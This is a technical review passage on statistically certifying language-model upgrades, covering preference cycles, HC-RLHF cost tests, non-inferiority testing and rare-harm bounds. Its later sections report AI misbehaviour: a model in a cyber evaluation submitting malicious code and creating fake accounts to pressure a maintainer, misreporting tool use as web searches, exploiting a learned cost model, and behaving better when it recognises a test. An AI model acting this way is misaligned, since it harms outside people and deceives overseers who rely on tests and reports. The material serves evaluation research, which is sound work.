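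Pairwise preferences can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of 67%. An operator who starts with A could correctly certify C as better than A, then B as better than C, and then A as better than B, returning to the original model after three successful upgrades. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would give the models equal scores and predict a win rate of 50% for each pair.

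*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) learns p(y, y′) directly instead of assuming a single score. The uncertainty about a pair of policies is then at most √(2C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. C is the largest possible ratio of the squared average error on that pair of policies to the average squared error on the logged pairs. It is small if a preference model that is accurate on the logged pairs must also be accurate on the new pairs.

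The smallest possible C depends on which preference functions the tester rules out. If any function is possible, C is of the same order as the second moment of the importance weights. Comparing a candidate with the baseline that generated the log involves one weight, and C is roughly 10,000 in the running example. Comparing two policies that are both far from the baseline involves the product of two weights. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption allows for cycles, but the dependence on response length returns unless the tester restricts people's preferences in some other way.

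An operator can prevent a series of upgrades from returning to the original baseline by requiring every release to beat that baseline as well as its predecessor. Later releases could still form a cycle among themselves, unless each new one has to beat every earlier release. The original preference log remains valid for comparing each release with the original baseline, and that comparison still needs only one weight. But each release tends to move further from the original model, so the log becomes less informative over time.

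## Testing on fresh responses from the new model

An operator can avoid importance weights altogether by running the candidate on a set of prompts and scoring what it writes. If n independent prompts each get one response with a score between 0 and 1, the approximate 95% lower bound on the candidate's expected score is

R̄ − 1.645 · s/√n,

where R̄ is the average score and s is the standard deviation. Neither the number of tokens nor the size of the vocabulary appears in this formula. The candidate chose every token itself, so each response counts exactly once, and s is at most about 0.5 however long the responses are.

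The table shows how much data is needed to reduce the margin to 0.02 in the running example, where the candidate shifts every 50/50 word choice to 55/45. The figures for logged responses assume that nearly every response earns the maximum reward, and the figures for fresh responses assume the largest possible spread of scores.

| Tokens per response | Logged responses needed | Fresh responses needed |
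|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,000 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 140 million | 1,700 |
| 2,000 | 3 trillion | 1,700 |

Older applications could rarely test a new policy on past cases. A hospital cannot know what a different dose would have done to last year's patients, or an advertiser whether visitors would have clicked on an ad they never saw. But a new language model can answer last year's prompts today, so the main shortage is again of trustworthy labels, and long answers take longer to check.

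### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian accept-or-keep design to fresh responses. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model on human preferences about which response is more helpful, and a *cost model* on human preferences about which is more harmful. It then splits the prompts into one set for training and one for the safety test.

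Training maximises the reward, with a KL penalty, under the limit

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest mean cost the user will accept. The second term makes the limit pessimistic. It forces the candidate to stay some way below τ, so that it will probably pass the later test. The researchers set

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the number of responses in each training update, m is the number of test prompts and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and 128 responses per update, which their settings imply, K is about 0.5.

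In the test, the candidate answers each reserved prompt and the cost model scores the answers. If C̄ is their average cost and s the standard deviation, the algorithm returns the candidate only if

C̄ + t · s/√m ≤ τ.

Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the operator can keep the existing model. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is only 0.02 standard deviations.

The paper proves that the probability of the algorithm returning a model with an expected cost above τ is at most δ. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts unless a few costs are extreme. It also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An appendix replaces the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which removes the normality assumption but requires bounded costs.

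The guarantee covers only the mean cost under the learned cost model. It does not limit how often the candidate gives very harmful responses or how harmful people would judge those responses to be. If 99% of responses have a cost of −2 and 1% have a cost of 20, the mean is −1.78, and the candidate meets a limit of zero.

### Zero failures in thirty trials

The researchers trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They measured the failure rate on the smallest, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and training sets of 1,000 examples resampled from their data. In 30 trials, every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out dataset.

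If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 9.5%. Even if the trials were independent, the result would only just support the promised limit of 10%. But they all came from one dataset, so any peculiarity of that dataset could have affected all 30.

A bigger problem is that the test never rejected a candidate. Every candidate was safe, so the researchers would have had the same record without the test. The candidates were probably all safe because the pessimistic training limit kept them about half a standard deviation below τ, roughly 25 times the margin the test required. The experiment shows that the training worked, but to find out whether the test catches bad models, researchers would have to run it on candidates slightly above τ.

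A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples, 4,000 test prompts and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the mean cost without the pessimistic term, missed the two strictest. This again suggests that pessimistic training helps, but the researchers ran only one trial, which provides little evidence about an error rate.

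### From a cost limit to non-degradation

A fixed limit such as τ = 0 is hard to interpret because preferences determine costs only up to a constant. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its preference data doesn't set the boundary between harmful and harmless responses at zero.

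Comparing the candidate with its baseline solves this problem. For each test prompt, the operator draws one response from each model and computes d, the baseline's cost minus the candidate's. The test accepts the candidate if

d̄ − t · s_d/√n ≥ −ε,

where d̄ and s_d are the mean and standard deviation of these differences and ε is the largest increase in cost that the operator will tolerate. The unknown constants cancel, as they do for rewards. The same test works for helpfulness if d is the candidate's reward minus the baseline's.

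The HC-RLHF paper includes a comparison of this kind but does not use it as a certificate. GPT-4o-mini judged responses from the trained Llama model and from the model it started as, on 100 unseen prompts. On harmlessness, the trained model won 85 comparisons, tied 8 and lost 7. If ties count as half a win, its win rate was 89%, with a 95% lower bound of about 84%. A hundred prompts were enough to detect such a large gain. Against Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF won 46, tied 25 and lost 29, and the lower bound on its win rate was 51.5%.

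### How many comparisons a small gain takes

Upgrades to a model that already works well are usually less dramatic. Suppose people compare fresh responses from the candidate and the baseline, and the candidate's true win rate is w. A test with a 5% error rate accepts the candidate with 80% probability if the number of comparisons is about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]².

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
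|---|---|
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons the test needs. For a gain of two percentage points, 1,700 comparisons give the candidate only an even chance of passing, and raising that chance to 80% takes more than twice as many. These numbers are the same for one-sentence answers and fifty-page reports, but the reports cost more to rate.

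### Margins

An operator who wants a new model because it is cheaper or faster only needs to know that it is not meaningfully worse. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the standard tool for this, a *non-inferiority test*. The tester chooses a margin in advance, based on which differences matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse by more than this margin, and the candidate passes only if the tester can reject that hypothesis.

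The sample size depends on the margin between the true win rate and the lowest acceptable one. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline needs about 620 comparisons if the margin is five points and about 15,500 if it is one point. With no margin, the candidate has only a 5% chance of passing, however many comparisons the operator collects.

A common mistake is to release a model unless the test detects harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this no-detected-harm rule with a non-inferiority test. Let D̂ be the estimated change in score, σ its standard error and ε the largest acceptable drop. The non-inferiority test requires D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε, while the no-detected-harm rule requires only D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε. If the true change is −0.20, ε is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, the no-detected-harm rule releases the model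 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Noisier data make the no-detected-harm rule more likely to release a bad model, so an operator can help one pass by testing it less.

The difference grows when a model must be acceptable for many groups of prompts, such as different languages. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 groups with 512 prompts each and made the candidate slightly worse than acceptable in one group. The no-detected-harm rule, which they corrected for multiple tests, released the candidate in 99.7% of trials. The non-inferiority test, which required a pass in every group, released it in 2.6%. This test needs no correction for the number of groups, because a bad candidate must pass in a group where it is bad to be released, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

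Good candidates become less likely to pass as groups are added, since they have more chances to fail. Suppose the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, scores are between 0 and 1, and the candidate is 0.05 above the lowest acceptable level in each group. For 80% power, the paper's formula then requires about 7,200 prompts with one group, and about 12,700 per group with 32 groups, or about 400,000 in total.

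Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 0.03. The Hoeffding margin for so few images is about 0.41, so no realistic candidate could pass. The procedure kept the old model every time, even in a second series where the proposed models were slightly more accurate on average.

### Using the same prompts for both models

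Pairing the two models' answers to the same prompts removes much of the noise. Suppose the baseline solves 70% of tasks and the candidate 72%. With separate tasks for each model, certifying the gain with 80% power takes about 6,400 tasks per model. If both attempt the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, about 1,500 tasks are enough, because tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add to the variance.

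Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use the exact McNemar test for such pairs. It counts the tasks that only the candidate solves (b) and those that only the baseline solves (c). If the candidate is no better, each disagreement favours it with probability at most one half, so the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c flips of a fair coin. With 20 disagreements, at least 15 must favour the candidate for it to pass at the 5% level. The exact calculation matters when disagreements are rare. If there are only three and all favour the candidate, a normal approximation accepts it, although the exact p-value is 12.5%.

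The experiment used versions of Qwen3-8B that sort bank customers' questions by topic. Of the 48 updates, 24 came from useful training and raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. The other 24 came from training that caused forgetting or overfitting. With 128 fresh pairs, the test accepted 21 of the 24 useful updates and none of the harmful ones. Installing every update would have lowered average accuracy by 11 points. 128 pairs were enough because the gains were much larger than the one or two points in the table above.

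Operators often already have the baseline's scores from when they chose it over other models. If they reuse those scores, they need to run only the candidate, so 256 model calls provide 256 pairs instead of 128. Statisticians normally advise against this because luck probably raised the chosen model's scores on the prompts used to select it. Chen and Li point out that this luck makes the candidate look worse by comparison, so a false upgrade is less likely. They prove that the error rate stays within 5% if scores are yes-or-no, tasks are independent and the developers fixed the plan for training the candidate before seeing the scores. In a retrospective analysis of 112 useful updates to models that inflect words, the test accepted 99 with reused scores and 86 with fresh pairs on the same budget.

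The tester can also stop as soon as the remaining results cannot change the decision, and this does not affect the error rate. When the test reused old scores, stopping early would have avoided 65% to 71% of the calls for the harmful updates to the banking model.

### Spending a fixed budget

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an operator must decide how to divide a fixed number of calls between new prompts and repeated runs. To estimate the average score over users' future prompts, the operator does better with new prompts. If scores have variance v between prompts and variance u between runs on the same prompt, N calls with r runs per prompt give an average with variance (rv + u)/N, which is smallest when r = 1.

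Repeated runs become useful when the set of tasks is fixed. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 outputs. They run every task once and repeat 220 tasks chosen at random. One run per task may accurately estimate the score over all planned runs, but repeats are needed to measure how often runs of the same task agree, and frequent agreement justifies a narrower interval. Their 95% intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals cover only the score on this fixed set of tasks, so a certificate for users' prompts would also have to account for how the tasks were chosen.

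When there are many candidates, the operator can use fewer calls on those that are clearly poor. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) presents a method for this that predicts missing scores from patterns across models and questions, then corrects the predictions with observed scores. The method needed up to 46% fewer calls than a standard adaptive method to find the best model 95% of the time. The winner still has to pass a test against the baseline on separate prompts. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, testing 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same number of examples, without correction, led to a release 97.5% of the time.

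Fresh responses can also be expensive. Tolochinsky and colleagues cite costs of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, and about $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks. For long agent tasks, runs may be as scarce as labels.

### Rare harms

If a harmful response occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is about e^(−pn). This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n responses with no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n (the *rule of three*). If none of 4,000 responses is harmful, the rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 responses with no harmful ones, and certifying one below one in a million takes three million.

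A good candidate can easily fail such a test. If its true rate of harmful responses is one in 50,000, it has a 45% chance of writing at least one among 30,000 responses.

Even so, fresh responses are far more informative about new harms than a weighted log. The candidate in the earlier example writes a harmful response one time in 10. A test on 1,000 logged responses accepted it about 90% of the time, while 30 fresh responses from the candidate would include a harmful one 96% of the time.

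Comparing two models' rates of a rare harm takes more data than bounding one model's rate. Suppose both models cause harm once in 10,000 responses, and the operator wants to rule out that the candidate's rate is twice the baseline's. A test with 80% power needs about 120,000 responses from each model. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this number only if they tend to fail on the same prompts.

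People cannot read that many responses for every release, so an automatic detector has to check most of them. If it misses half of the harmful responses and flags none of the n it checks, that result limits the true rate only to 6/n. Estimating how many it misses requires a collection of human-labelled harmful responses, and a new model may produce kinds of harm not in the collection.

### Training against the scorer

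In HC-RLHF, the same cost model scores responses in both training and testing, so reserving prompts for the test guards against a candidate that has memorised its training prompts but not against one that exploits the cost model. Suppose the cost model gives a lower cost to any answer that opens with a disclaimer, however harmful the rest may be. A candidate that learned in training to add disclaimers will add them on all 4,000 test prompts, and using more prompts will make the cost estimate more precise without correcting this bias. An appendix to the paper mentions this risk of *overoptimisation*, in which scores from a learned reward keep rising while actual quality falls.

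The operator needs labels from a source not used in training, ideally people who read the candidate's responses. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of these labels the test needs. A second automatic judge is cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the cost model, especially if both were trained on the same preference data.

### Changing prompts

A certificate based on last month's prompts may not hold next month, because the mix of prompts can change. Suppose the candidate scores 0.01 higher than the baseline on ordinary prompts and 0.30 lower on attempts to extract dangerous information. If such attempts make up 1% of prompts, the candidate is better by 0.007 on average. If they rise to 5%, it is worse by about 0.006. A test that requires the candidate to be no worse than the baseline in each group would catch this. A candidate that meets this requirement is also no worse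 on any mixture of the groups, as long as the prompts within each group stay similar.

The largest study of how well fresh responses predict behaviour in use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. Automatic graders measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these with the rates in actual use after release.

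The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

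A confidence bound would not have covered that error, because even two cases in a sample of 100,000 would give a 95% upper bound of only 6.3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. Without these differences, the largest error from outdated conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. A test's result could therefore depend on which weeks its prompts came from.

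### Tasks where a trial can do harm

An agent that sends emails or changes files can do damage during the test itself, whereas a model answering stored prompts in private harms nobody. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against people outside the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted and concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

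One alternative is to simulate the outside world. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate tool responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

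Even convincing simulations can miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had not caught these failures, and the company paused access to the model. If no simulation is good enough and a live trial is too dangerous, the operator has only the baseline's logs. The 2015 test was designed for that situation, but its weights are least usable on long agent runs.

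### Models that recognise tests

All these tests assume that the candidate behaves the same in the test as in use. This assumption has become less safe as models have learned to recognise tests. An operator could check it by monitoring the model after release, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

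Recognising a test biases the result only when it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose two models both cause harm in 1% of real uses but cause none whenever they recognise a test. If the baseline recognises 20% of test prompts and the candidate 60%, their measured harm rates will be 0.8% and 0.4%. With enough prompts, the test will certify the candidate as an improvement with high confidence, even though both models cause harm equally often in real use.

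The evidence on how much awareness of a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which stated awareness had little causal effect on open-weight reasoning models, another in which awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third in which it reduced covert actions. OpenAI found that reasoning about features of a situation such as whether it is a test increased during reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned candidate may well be more aware than its baseline. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report how much these choices changed the results, or in which direction.

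Using real prompts is the best available protection against a model that behaves better when tested. A model responds only to its input, so it cannot detect a test whose inputs have the same distribution as inputs in use. Williams and colleagues asked a version of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated deployments and 5.4% of real conversations. This protection is weaker for agents, because any unrealistic response from a simulated tool could reveal the test.
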